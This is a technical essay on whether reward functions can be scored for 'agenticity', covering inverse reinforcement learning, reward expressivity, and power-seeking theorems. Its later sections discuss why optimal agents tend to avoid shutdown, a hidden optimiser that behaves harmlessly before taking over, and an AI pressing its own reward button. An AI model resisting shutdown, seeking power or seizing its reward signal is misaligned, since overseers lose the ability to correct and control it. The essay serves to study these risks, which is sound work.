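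Some jumps are unavoidable. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule for turning reward functions into policies is continuous and ignores positive scaling, it must give the same policy for every reward function. Their proof covers policies that give every action some probability. The same argument works for scores that ignore positive scaling. If we multiply the arrival reward by 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, its score stays the same while the reward approaches zero everywhere. A continuous score must therefore give the arrival reward the same value as the zero reward, and it must give the button reward that value too.

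Any useful score that ignores scale must therefore be discontinuous at the zero reward. STARC distances are discontinuous there because, by convention, they leave a trivial reward as zero instead of dividing it by its size. In the Euclidean version, this puts a trivial reward at a distance of 1 from every nontrivial reward. The convention wouldn't fix the problem with Kapelko's ideal in the corridor, where the ideal is trivial and so would be equally far from the arrival reward and the button reward.

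### Conduct in every environment

The two views might agree if "policy" meant what a machine would do on every map. The arrival and shaped rewards would then have the same policy, and the button reward would have a different one. Someone who scores reward functions but ignores shaping would group these three the same way.

Considering several maps also makes foresight a more useful measure. When a one-step-greedy agent chooses a button under a shaped version of the arrival reward, only the states that the buttons lead to matter, because the term −Φ(s) is the same for both buttons. To do well, the agent must prefer landing in state 1 to landing in state 0 when it is in state 0 on the original map, but must have the opposite preference when it is in state 1 on the second map. No single choice of potentials can produce both preferences, so shaping can't remove the need for foresight on both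 maps at once. Under the button reward, a greedy agent does well on every map. Foresight measured across several maps therefore ranks the arrival reward above the button reward, and shaping can't change this result.

The agreement depends on treating the map as separate from the state. If each state also included the machine's current map, the designer could choose different potentials for each map, and a greedy agent would again do well on both.

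The answer also depends on whether "conduct" means only the best plan on each map or the whole ordering of policies. Suppose one reward function gives 0 for right and −1 for left, and another is the same except that left in state 3 gives −5. Always pressing right is the only optimal policy under both, on every map, because right gives 0 and left gives a negative reward in every state. But the second function penalizes left five times as heavily in state 3 as elsewhere, so the two rank imperfect policies differently even on the original map. A supporter of the policy view could give them the same score, while someone who wants the score to reflect all preferences between policies might not.

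The main difficulty is that a trained machine may not have any such map-by-map policy. In the original corridor, it may have learned only which button to press in each state. The plan that takes the new link comes from solving the task again with the arrival reward and the second map, so it is the plan of an ideal planner that has both. The policy view therefore reaches agreement by scoring something that the reward function determines but the machine may lack. If a machine learned from the arrival reward to always press right, and is then put on the second map without retraining, it moves to state 1 and presses right against the wall, just as the machine trained on the button reward does.

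## Whether behaviour is enough to identify a goal

Scoring a policy with MEG or the coherence measure requires reasoning backwards from behaviour to possible goals. The standard objection, which the bottle cap illustrated, is that every behaviour fits some goal, so finding a goal that fits proves nothing.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward function

Take any policy π that gives one definite action in each state, and reward exactly the actions it takes:

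R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The proof that π is optimal takes two lines:

1. No step pays more than 1, so no policy can have a return above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).
2. The policy π earns 1 on every step, whatever state it starts from, so its return is exactly 1 / (1 − γ).

Any policy that departs from π in a state it actually reaches earns less. (A policy that tosses coins is optimal for the constant reward, but no reward function makes it the only optimal policy. If both buttons are equally good, always pressing one of them is just as good as tossing.)

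For the policy of always pressing right, R_π is the button reward. People who feel that the button reward isn't much of a goal should feel the same about every reward function constructed this way.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact against the claim that advanced AI must be goal-directed because it will be coherent. A coherent system chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021)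 also argues against Shah. Even if such a force exists, a tester scoring a single system can't treat the existence of a fitting utility function as evidence that the system is goal-directed.

The same difficulty troubled inverse reinforcement learning from the start. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and names degeneracy, the existence of many such functions, as a key issue. In the corridor, suppose the reward depends only on the state the machine is in, with r₀ to r₃ for the four states. Always right is then optimal exactly when

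r₃ ≥ r₂

1.9r₃ ≥ r₁ + 0.9r₂

1.71r₃ + 0.19r₂ ≥ r₀ + 0.9r₁

0.81r₃ + 0.09r₂ + 0.1r₁ ≥ r₀

A reward of 1 in state 3 alone satisfies all four conditions. So do rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a reward of 1 in both state 1 and state 3, and a reward of 0 everywhere.

### One policy, many pairs of goal and planner

Those inequalities assume that the machine is optimal, and a tester who drops that assumption needs another. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward function from a policy requires a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. Most methods use one of three simple models, all of which roughly assume that the system is optimal apart from some noise. Real people seldom fit these models.

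In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the case where the behavioural model is also unknown. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. For any R and any π, such a planner exists, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

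Here are five pairs that all produce the policy of always pressing right:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| ignores the reward and returns "always right" | 0 for everything |
| picks the highest immediate reward | button reward |
| picks the lowest immediate reward | button reward with its sign reversed |
| maximises the return | arrival reward |
| minimises the return | arrival reward with its sign reversed |

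Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. One might hope to discard them by preferring the simplest explanation, but this doesn't work. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short instruction, so the policy can't be much more complex than any pair that explains it. And one can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions. If p_π is the planner that always returns π, then for every pair (p, R) that explains π,

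K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. The other two degenerate pairs have the same bound. Reversing both signs is also cheap, so the last pair in the table is about as simple as the one above it. (All this assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could always invent a language that gives a favourite pair the shortest code.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would think correct for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they leave this as a conjecture. Their evidence includes anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, change how much that person will pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between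 cultures, and sometimes in one person from day to day. Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about likely goals and likely mistakes that they didn't learn from observation.

An agenticity score doesn't have to identify the goal, so it doesn't need to distinguish maximising the arrival reward from minimising its reverse, which takes the same amount of planning. The difference between the first and fourth rows matters more, because the first attributes no goal to the machine. But the shortest program that returns a complicated policy might itself search for the best plan. The first row would then describe the machine as having no goal even though its planner was pursuing one, and someone would have to read the program to notice.

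### Restricting the reward functions

Most defenders of behavioural scores would reply that the candidate rewards should never have included R_π, which rewards π for acting exactly as it does. If a tester admits only rewards for outcomes, a goal explains a policy only if the policy tends to bring about the outcomes that goal rewards.

How much this excludes depends on the environment. Suppose the corridor's tester admits any reward for arriving in a state, but none for pressing a button. From each state the machine can reach two states, and it goes to the one worth more. The tester can give the states any values by choosing the four rewards, so a policy lacks an explanation only if the comparisons its choices imply form a cycle. For example, if a policy presses right in states 0 and 2 and left in states 1 and 3, state 1 would have to be worth more than state 0, state 0 more than state 2,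 state 2 more than state 3, and state 3 more than state 1. The policy that presses the opposite button in every state also implies a cycle. Each of the other 14 of the 16 policies is the only optimal policy for some reward of this kind.

Exactly two policies fail, however long the corridor is. But if the machine could move directly from any of the four states to any other, or stay put, it would have to head for the same best state from everywhere to pass. Only four of the 256 possible policies would do so.

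The problem of what counts as an outcome also applies to this reply. If each state included the last button pressed, the button reward would count as a reward for an outcome.

Requiring sparsity is stricter. If a reward may be nonzero for only one combination of state and button, just five of the corridor's 16 policies, including always left, are uniquely optimal for some reward. Ng and Russell used a softer version. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they added a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero, and raising the penalty's coefficient makes the inferred reward simpler. The penalty isn't enough by itself, because a reward of zero everywhere would incur no penalty and make every policy optimal. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the early methods also selected the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms others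 by the largest margin.

Restrictions like these keep the behavioural view from being trivial. But a tester who allows rewards for places but not for presses, or sparse rewards but not dense ones, has already judged which reward functions describe real goals. Defenders of the reward view want a score to express that same judgement.

### Comparing with random policies

Another reply is that a good fit means little unless the goal predicts behaviour better than chance. MEG and the coherence measure both make this comparison, but they still require a restriction on which goals are allowed. If MEG's class of utility functions includes R_π for every π, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it is the only optimal policy for its own R_π, apart from policies that differ from it only in unreachable states.

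The coherence measure avoids this by counting how many reward functions favour a policy, so one made-up reward has little influence. The difficulty is choosing how to draw the rewards. Suppose the machine has a discount of 0, so only the next reward counts, and each of the eight combinations of state and button gets a separate random reward. Either button is then equally likely to be the better one in each state, so all 16 policies are equally likely to be optimal and each scores exactly 1.

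With the same machine and baseline, we can instead draw a random reward for arriving in each of the four states. Always moving right is then optimal when state 3 has the highest reward and state 0 the lowest, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders. Its probability of being optimal is 1/12, compared with 1/16 for a random policy, so it scores 1.33. A policy that moves to the middle and alternates between states 1 and 2 scores 2.67, and the two policies with circular choices score 0. Comparing with random policies improves on a yes-or-no test by measuring degree, but in this example all the differences between policies come from the decision to reward arrival in states.

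### Observing the system in many environments

If a tester explains a machine's behaviour with a made-up reward for its exact button presses, the explanation may fail when the map changes. On the second map, with its walls and link from state 0 to state 3, a planner pursuing the arrival reward presses left in state 0. The tester would then see that the button reward was the wrong explanation for its earlier behaviour.

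Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, made this idea precise. They consider a machine that also values randomness, so that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Its rewards satisfy

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where λ is the weight on randomness and V(s) is the value of state s. On one map of the corridor, this gives eight equations with 12 unknowns, namely eight rewards and four state values. A second map gives eight more equations but only four more unknowns, because the rewards stay the same. If the maps differ enough, the tester can recover the reward up to a constant. Observing the machine under two different discounts also works.

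The result covers rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If a reward also depends on the next state, potential shaping can change it without changing which policies are optimal, so the change cannot be detected from optimal behaviour on any number of maps.

A tester who uses this method must assume that the system keeps one reward function across all environments and finds a suitable policy in each. The wire does neither. If the state recorded which map the machine was on, the tester could choose a reward function that rewards exactly the presses the machine makes on each map, and the triviality objection would apply again.

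More seriously, the method assumes a known planner. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing more environments may not help when the planner is unknown. Minimising the negative of the arrival reward produces the same behaviour as maximising the arrival reward on every map. Observation in many environments can therefore distinguish the button reward from the arrival reward if the machine is a competent planner, but it can't establish that it is one.

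### Behaviour that no reward function captures

Reward functions may be able to explain any single policy, but Markov rewards cannot describe every task, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Markov rewards depend only on the current step, as all the rewards in the corridor do. For such rewards, the finding limits Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

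In one of the paper's examples, a machine on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In a corridor with four states, where the machine can move only left or right, two policies are acceptable: always left and always right. If a Markov reward made both optimal in every state, left and right would be equally good in every state, and all 16 possible policies would be optimal. So no Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

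Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express some sets of acceptable policies, some orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories. This doesn't contradict the two-line proof, which concerns one policy at a time. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found that some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

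A machine that picks a direction and sticks to it seems at least as purposeful as one that always goes right, so a behavioural score built on Markov rewards could miss a real pattern. The tester can fix this by adding the last button pressed to the state and rewarding repetition. The tester can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Both remedies expand the range of goals that can be expressed, which makes it easier to invent a goal for any behaviour.

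Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe goals differently, as preferences between possible histories, including uncertain ones. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
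- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount.

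Under the fifth axiom, a first step can weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. The same-direction task breaks this rule, since right is better after right and left is better after left. Aversion to variance can also break it. For example, a machine might receive 0 or 1 by chance and then choose whether to add 0 or 1. If its goal favours a high total but penalises variance heavily enough, its best choice is to add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this dependence on what the machine received earlier only if the state includes that history. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly from the axioms that rewards can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

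Bowling and colleagues also object to Abel and colleagues' definition of a goal as a set or ordering of policies. They use the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is already a policy, they point out, the only computation left is to carry out that policy or express it in another form. In the corridor, "always press right" is a complete set of instructions that the wire can follow, whereas a machine told to "be in state 3" still has to find the route.

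The remark is a good argument against treating a policy as a goal, but it doesn't rule out every behavioural score. MEG compares a policy with a utility function that the tester specifies separately, so there is still a difference between having a goal and working out how to achieve it.

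## Whether the score may depend on the environment

If agenticity belongs to the reward function alone, changing the map should not change the score. But the behavior a reward produces in a machine always depends on what the map allows. In the original corridor, the machine must search three moves ahead to find the arrival reward. If one press of right led from every state to state 3, searching one move ahead would be enough. If a wall sealed off state 3, no press would earn anything, so there would be nothing to plan for.

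Skalse included this question in his list for the researchers he mentored. *Joar questions*, written by one participant, calls agenticity "a quantity completely independent of the environment". It argues that any reward function will produce no agentic behaviour in some environment and as much as possible in another, but that this reflects the circumstances and not the function. A score that varied with the environment would only measure how well the function and the environment suit each other. *Joar questions* also raises the practical concern that an optimiser inside a model might behave harmlessly until a particular situation arose and then take over.

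This treats agenticity like fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but saying how fragile it is requires specifying a test, such as a fall from a table. The participant's own definition similarly requires specifying an environment, because it includes empowerment, which, as the participant acknowledges, depends completely on the transition function. Kapelko's later score also needs a transition function, because STARC averages rewards over the possible next states.

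The choice also affects which rewards must get equal scores. If a score is defined relative to an environment, Skalse thinks it reasonable for it to give rewards the same value when they order policies the same way in that environment. On the original map, the arrival reward orders policies the same way as a reward of 1 for pressing right in state 2 or state 3. A score that ignores the environment could give these two rewards different values.

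### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) investigates how much the environment alone determines which actions are optimal. It fixes the environment, varies the reward function, and identifies the actions that are optimal for most reward functions. One example is Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. The paper keeps the game's rules but ignores its scoring, and considers every way of assigning rewards to the game's states.

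A simplified version by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, has only three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
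| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six assignments favour staying alive. The argument works for any numbers. If the ghost is strictly the best ending in an assignment, swapping its value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so for every assignment that favours death, at least two favour survival.

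Turner and colleagues call the set of all reorderings of one reward function its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, though they also give conditions under which strictly more members favour the first action in some orbits.

Their theorems require a certain symmetry in the environment. Suppose a machine can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the machine can stay in either state or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the machine can't stay in one of the two states. Every option on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, and the right has more besides. So whatever the discount, going right is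 optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as going left. Shutting down leaves only one possible future, the fewest of the three choices.

They measure the power that a state gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the optimal return from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the discount is 0.9. The shutdown state then has a power of 0.50, the state in the left-hand room where the machine can stay has 0.59, and each of the two states in the right-hand room has 0.67.

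An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another small environment, Turner and colleagues compare two routes, one to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to the lower-power state is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions.

The Pac-Man argument uses a theorem about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any given one of them, most reward functions favour not settling there. The agent might still pass through that state on its way elsewhere. But it can't leave "game over" once it gets there, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

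These results cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but note that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

### Decision rules that can be retargeted

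Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't need optimal behaviour. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. A rule is retargetable from death to fruit if some reordering turns every parameter that makes death more likely than fruit into one that makes fruit more likely. If n reorderings do this without producing the same parameter twice, then in each orbit at least n times as many parameters make fruit more likely as make death more likely.

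A rule that always chooses the best ending is retargetable in this sense. A rule that picks one of the three endings at random is also retargetable, because it leads to fruit two-thirds of the time, whatever the parameter is. A rule that always chooses the ghost isn't. Since the random rule is retargetable without pursuing anything, retargetability can't define agenticity.

Their next example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. After 1,000 steps, the game can show far more distinct screens outside the first room than inside it. A planner that could reach any of them and chose the most valuable one would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

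Changing the rewards for items can send an agent out of the first room only if its learning algorithm is good enough to find the way out. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't learn to leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stayed for the key because the key was worth more, swapping the two rewards would send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. On their account, even the reward function and the environment together don't determine whether a system seeks power.

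The tendency can also reverse when rewards attach to actions instead of outcomes. Suppose that, at the start of the game, four of the five possible actions kill the player and only climbing down the ladder doesn't. If each action has its own reward and the player takes the one with the highest reward, most reward functions lead to death. If the rewards attach to later states instead, most reward functions favour climbing down, even though the environment is the same. The button reward attaches to actions, so it is not among the reward functions counted in the theorems about rewards for states.

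### Power in any decision tree

Theorems that assume a particular kind of environment offer limited support for a claim about goals in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney looks for results that hold in any finite decision tree. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one branch offers every distribution that another does, plus others, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. If the first branch extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

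Tarsney assumes that random utilities don't favour any outcome in advance or exclude any range of utility functions. He also assigns zero probability to utility functions that value every outcome equally, since a system with no preferences doesn't seem to be a genuine agent. In the corridor, the second assumption would exclude the constant reward.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither branch offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. On the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest.

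| Agent | Expected utility, rule one out | Expected utility, raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly wants protection against a bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of a good one. We can't tell which branch most random agents would choose without knowing how common each kind is.

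The results are more predictive when an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few agents would prefer anything else unless they already expected to do very well or had to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks the results may not be very informative about AI systems in a world with many powerful parties, where none could hope to gain that much power. He also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems would resemble random ones. Those goals could include an aversion to seeking power, though he suggests that, to an observer who knows nothing about them, an attraction to it is just as likely.

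### What the counts imply for agentic rewards

In environments with the right symmetry, Skalse's link between agentic rewards and convergent instrumental goals would make most reward functions over states agentic. The form of a reward function would then have little to do with whether it is agentic. For example, values of 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple favour death, while swapping the first two values favours survival. Both assignments contain the same numbers and are equally sparse, so telling them apart requires knowing which ending each number is assigned to.

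The same thing happens in the corridor if pressing left in state 0 now switches the machine off for good. Five reward functions give 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, one for each state. The one that rewards the off state favours switching off, and the other four, including the arrival reward, favour staying on.

One could try to make the score independent of the environment by averaging over many maps. But if the average gives equal weight to every way of relabelling the states, all five versions must get the same score, because "off" is then only a name. (The arrival reward and the button reward could still get different scores, since no relabelling of states turns one into the other.) Separating a reward for being off from a reward for being in state 3 requires an assumption about environments, namely that the off state works the same way on every map.

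Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the counts depend on how someone draws the environment. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent can move freely between harmless activities, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If the corridor had ten connected off states instead of one, ten of the single-state reward's 14 versions would favour switching off.

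Thorstad argues that both possible replies raise problems for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could deal with resistance to shutdown by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between dream states, but then the number of states no longer matters and the original argument loses its force. The second reply seems more plausible. It means that one has to judge which differences between states an agent might care about before counting the states.

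Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a particular agent by reordering its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery better, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Listing more crimes he could commit against her would increase the number of reorderings that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any likelier to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reorderings may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The objection matters even more for a score, because an inspector usually has one reward function to assess and can work out what it favours in a given environment without considering its reorderings.

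Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent would actually pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a reward function could make control over other agents useful but penalise taking it so heavily that the optimal policy never takes it. Skalse's criterion is ambiguous about such cases, so a definition of agentic rewards has to specify whether instrumental goals need only be useful or whether the optimal policy must pursue them.

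### Scores for chains and grids

*Implementation*, another unreviewed page of notes from the SPAR project, reports toy calculations. The author scored four chains, which resemble the corridor and offer two actions, and three grids, which offer four actions. The score combined several measures, including empowerment and one based on STARC.

| Environment and reward | Empowerment | Composite score |
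|---|---|---|
| Grid, goal | 0.74 | 0.603 |
| Grid, cliff | 0.74 | 0.582 |
| Grid, local | 0.74 | 0.573 |
| Chain, dense | 0.50 | 0.531 |
| Chain, progress | 0.50 | 0.522 |
| Chain, lottery | 0.50 | 0.489 |
| Chain, terminal | 0.50 | 0.489 |

Every grid scores higher than the chain does with any of the four rewards tried on it. The author attributes this to empowerment, which is the same for all rewards in a given environment. Empowerment may be only part of the explanation, because a second composite on the page, listed without empowerment, also ranks all the grids above the chains. Either way, the gap is awkward for a number meant to describe the reward function. The dense chain scores higher than the terminal chain, whose reward is sparse, although Skalse had tentatively suggested sparsity as a mark of agentic rewards.

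Random environments gave a different result. The author generated 50 for each of six settings, each with five or ten states and rewards drawn from one of three probability distributions. In five of the six settings, the reward function explained more of the variance than the transition function, whose share ranged from 6% to 39%. In the sixth, the transition function explained 67%.

The two results are compatible. Random environments of the same size probably resemble one another more than a grid resembles a chain, so the reward accounts for more of the variation. The environment's share therefore depends on which environments are compared. The page also contains numerical errors. It gives the change in one measure after potential shaping as 4.66 × 10⁹ but marks this as verified to be zero, so the exponent is evidently missing a minus sign.

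### The thermostat and the frame of reference

To say what the environment is, someone first has to decide where the machine ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is one of several choices behind any measurement of agency, and they call the whole set of choices a reference frame. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and use a thermostat as their main example:

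- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. An observer could count the heater as part of the thermostat or as part of the room.
- The system is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it. In less obvious cases, the answer can depend on which variables someone includes in a causal model.
- The system has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill.
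- The system adapts its behaviour to what it observes. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule that connects them stays the same, so whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change.

A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions, and each requires a choice that Abel and colleagues consider arbitrary. They conclude that one observer can correctly call the thermostat an agent while another correctly denies that it is one.

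Reward functions depend on the first of these choices too, because writing R(s, a, s′) requires separating the machine's actions from the states of its environment. For example, if we counted the right-hand button as part of the corridor instead of the machine, the button reward would become a reward for an outcome. Even if a score for reward functions ignored the map, it would still depend on how we separated the machine from its environment.

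But the choice between frames needn't be arbitrary, because some predict more than others. Suppose someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 18. A working thermostat changes its output, and the broken one doesn't. An observer who thought both had the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees would be wrong about the first, and one who thought both had the goal of following the dial would be wrong about the second. Saying that the rock wants to roll down the hill predicts nothing that gravity doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a principle for choosing frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

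Testers could also state the boundary and the set of environments they used, much as people give a passenger's speed relative to the train or to the ground. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting agenticity scores. So two laboratories that drew the boundary differently might both measure correctly and still be unable to compare their results.

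## Whether the training reward predicts what the trained system is like

The phrase "the policy it induces" implies that training on a reward function ends in an optimal policy. Real training starts with some other policy and changes it a little at a time. It can stall before reaching an optimal policy, or end with one that is optimal only in the situations that came up during training.

### What one update does

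Much of the reinforcement learning now applied to language models uses policy gradients. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, set out a common version, which works like this:

1. The network attempts the same task G times, choosing each action at random according to its current probabilities.
2. Each attempt i receives a total reward Rᵢ.
3. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
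4. The trainer adjusts the network's parameters slightly. Actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely in the situations where the network took them, and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The reward is used only as a number that sets the direction and size of the adjustment, and the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. If all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing.

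Suppose the corridor machine starts out pressing left or right with equal probability, with three presses per attempt, eight attempts per update and no discount. Under the arrival reward, an attempt earns something only if the machine presses right all three times, so all eight attempts fail in 34% of updates. Under the button reward, an attempt can earn 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all eight attempts earn the same amount in less than 0.1% of updates. If the machine instead starts out pressing left 99% of the time, only one attempt in a million earns the arrival reward, but about a fifth of updates still include a press of right that the button reward can strengthen. The two rewards have the same optimal policy, but a developer with a limited budget might reach it only with the button reward.

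Even successful training can leave open what the machine has learned. Imagine a lamp that marks the rewarded end of the corridor, which in training is always the right. A very simple network ignores the machine's position, computes

z = 2w₁ + d·w₂

and presses right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here d is +1 if the lamp is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, w₁ is a general leaning to the right, and w₂ is a leaning towards the lamp. Both start at zero. Since d is always +1 in training, every update moves w₁ exactly twice as far as w₂. By the time w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, the machine presses right 99% of the time. If someone then moves the lamp to the left, z falls from 5 to 3 and the machine still presses right 95% of the time. Had the 2 stood in front of w₂ instead, the same training would have produced a machine that presses left 95% of the time, following the lamp. The reward function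 is identical in both cases, and what decides the outcome is which signal the network picks up more easily.

### Reward as reinforcement or as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner concludes from this kind of process that reward is generally best understood as something that shapes a network, not as a goal the network takes on. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

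His example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The network is presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so the updates strengthen its responses to those. Later the AI may work out that it could trigger an update by pressing the button itself. But nothing in its training has given it a tendency to seek updates, and it has a reason to avoid this one, which would turn it into a system that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is.

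Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that wants reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a machine gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. So we can't infer that a system wants reward just because training selected for it, though this argument doesn't show which of the correlated goals a network will end up with.

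People often summarise the thesis by saying that reward reinforces whatever computation led to it. Turner dropped that wording in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The update described above gives an exception. An attempt that earns 1 in a group averaging 2 has a negative advantage, so its actions become less likely even though they earned a reward.

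A more serious reply is that a trained network can learn to pursue reward. Suppose the lamp is gone and the rewarded end of the corridor switches without warning every hundred steps. A network with no memory can at best favour one end or wander between them. A network that remembers its recent rewards can do much better by staying put while the rewards arrive and crossing the corridor when they stop. Policy-gradient training would favour that strategy, and the network would then follow the reward wherever the trainer moved it, even with its parameters frozen. The training algorithm has no goal in either case, but in this one it has produced a network that seeks reward.

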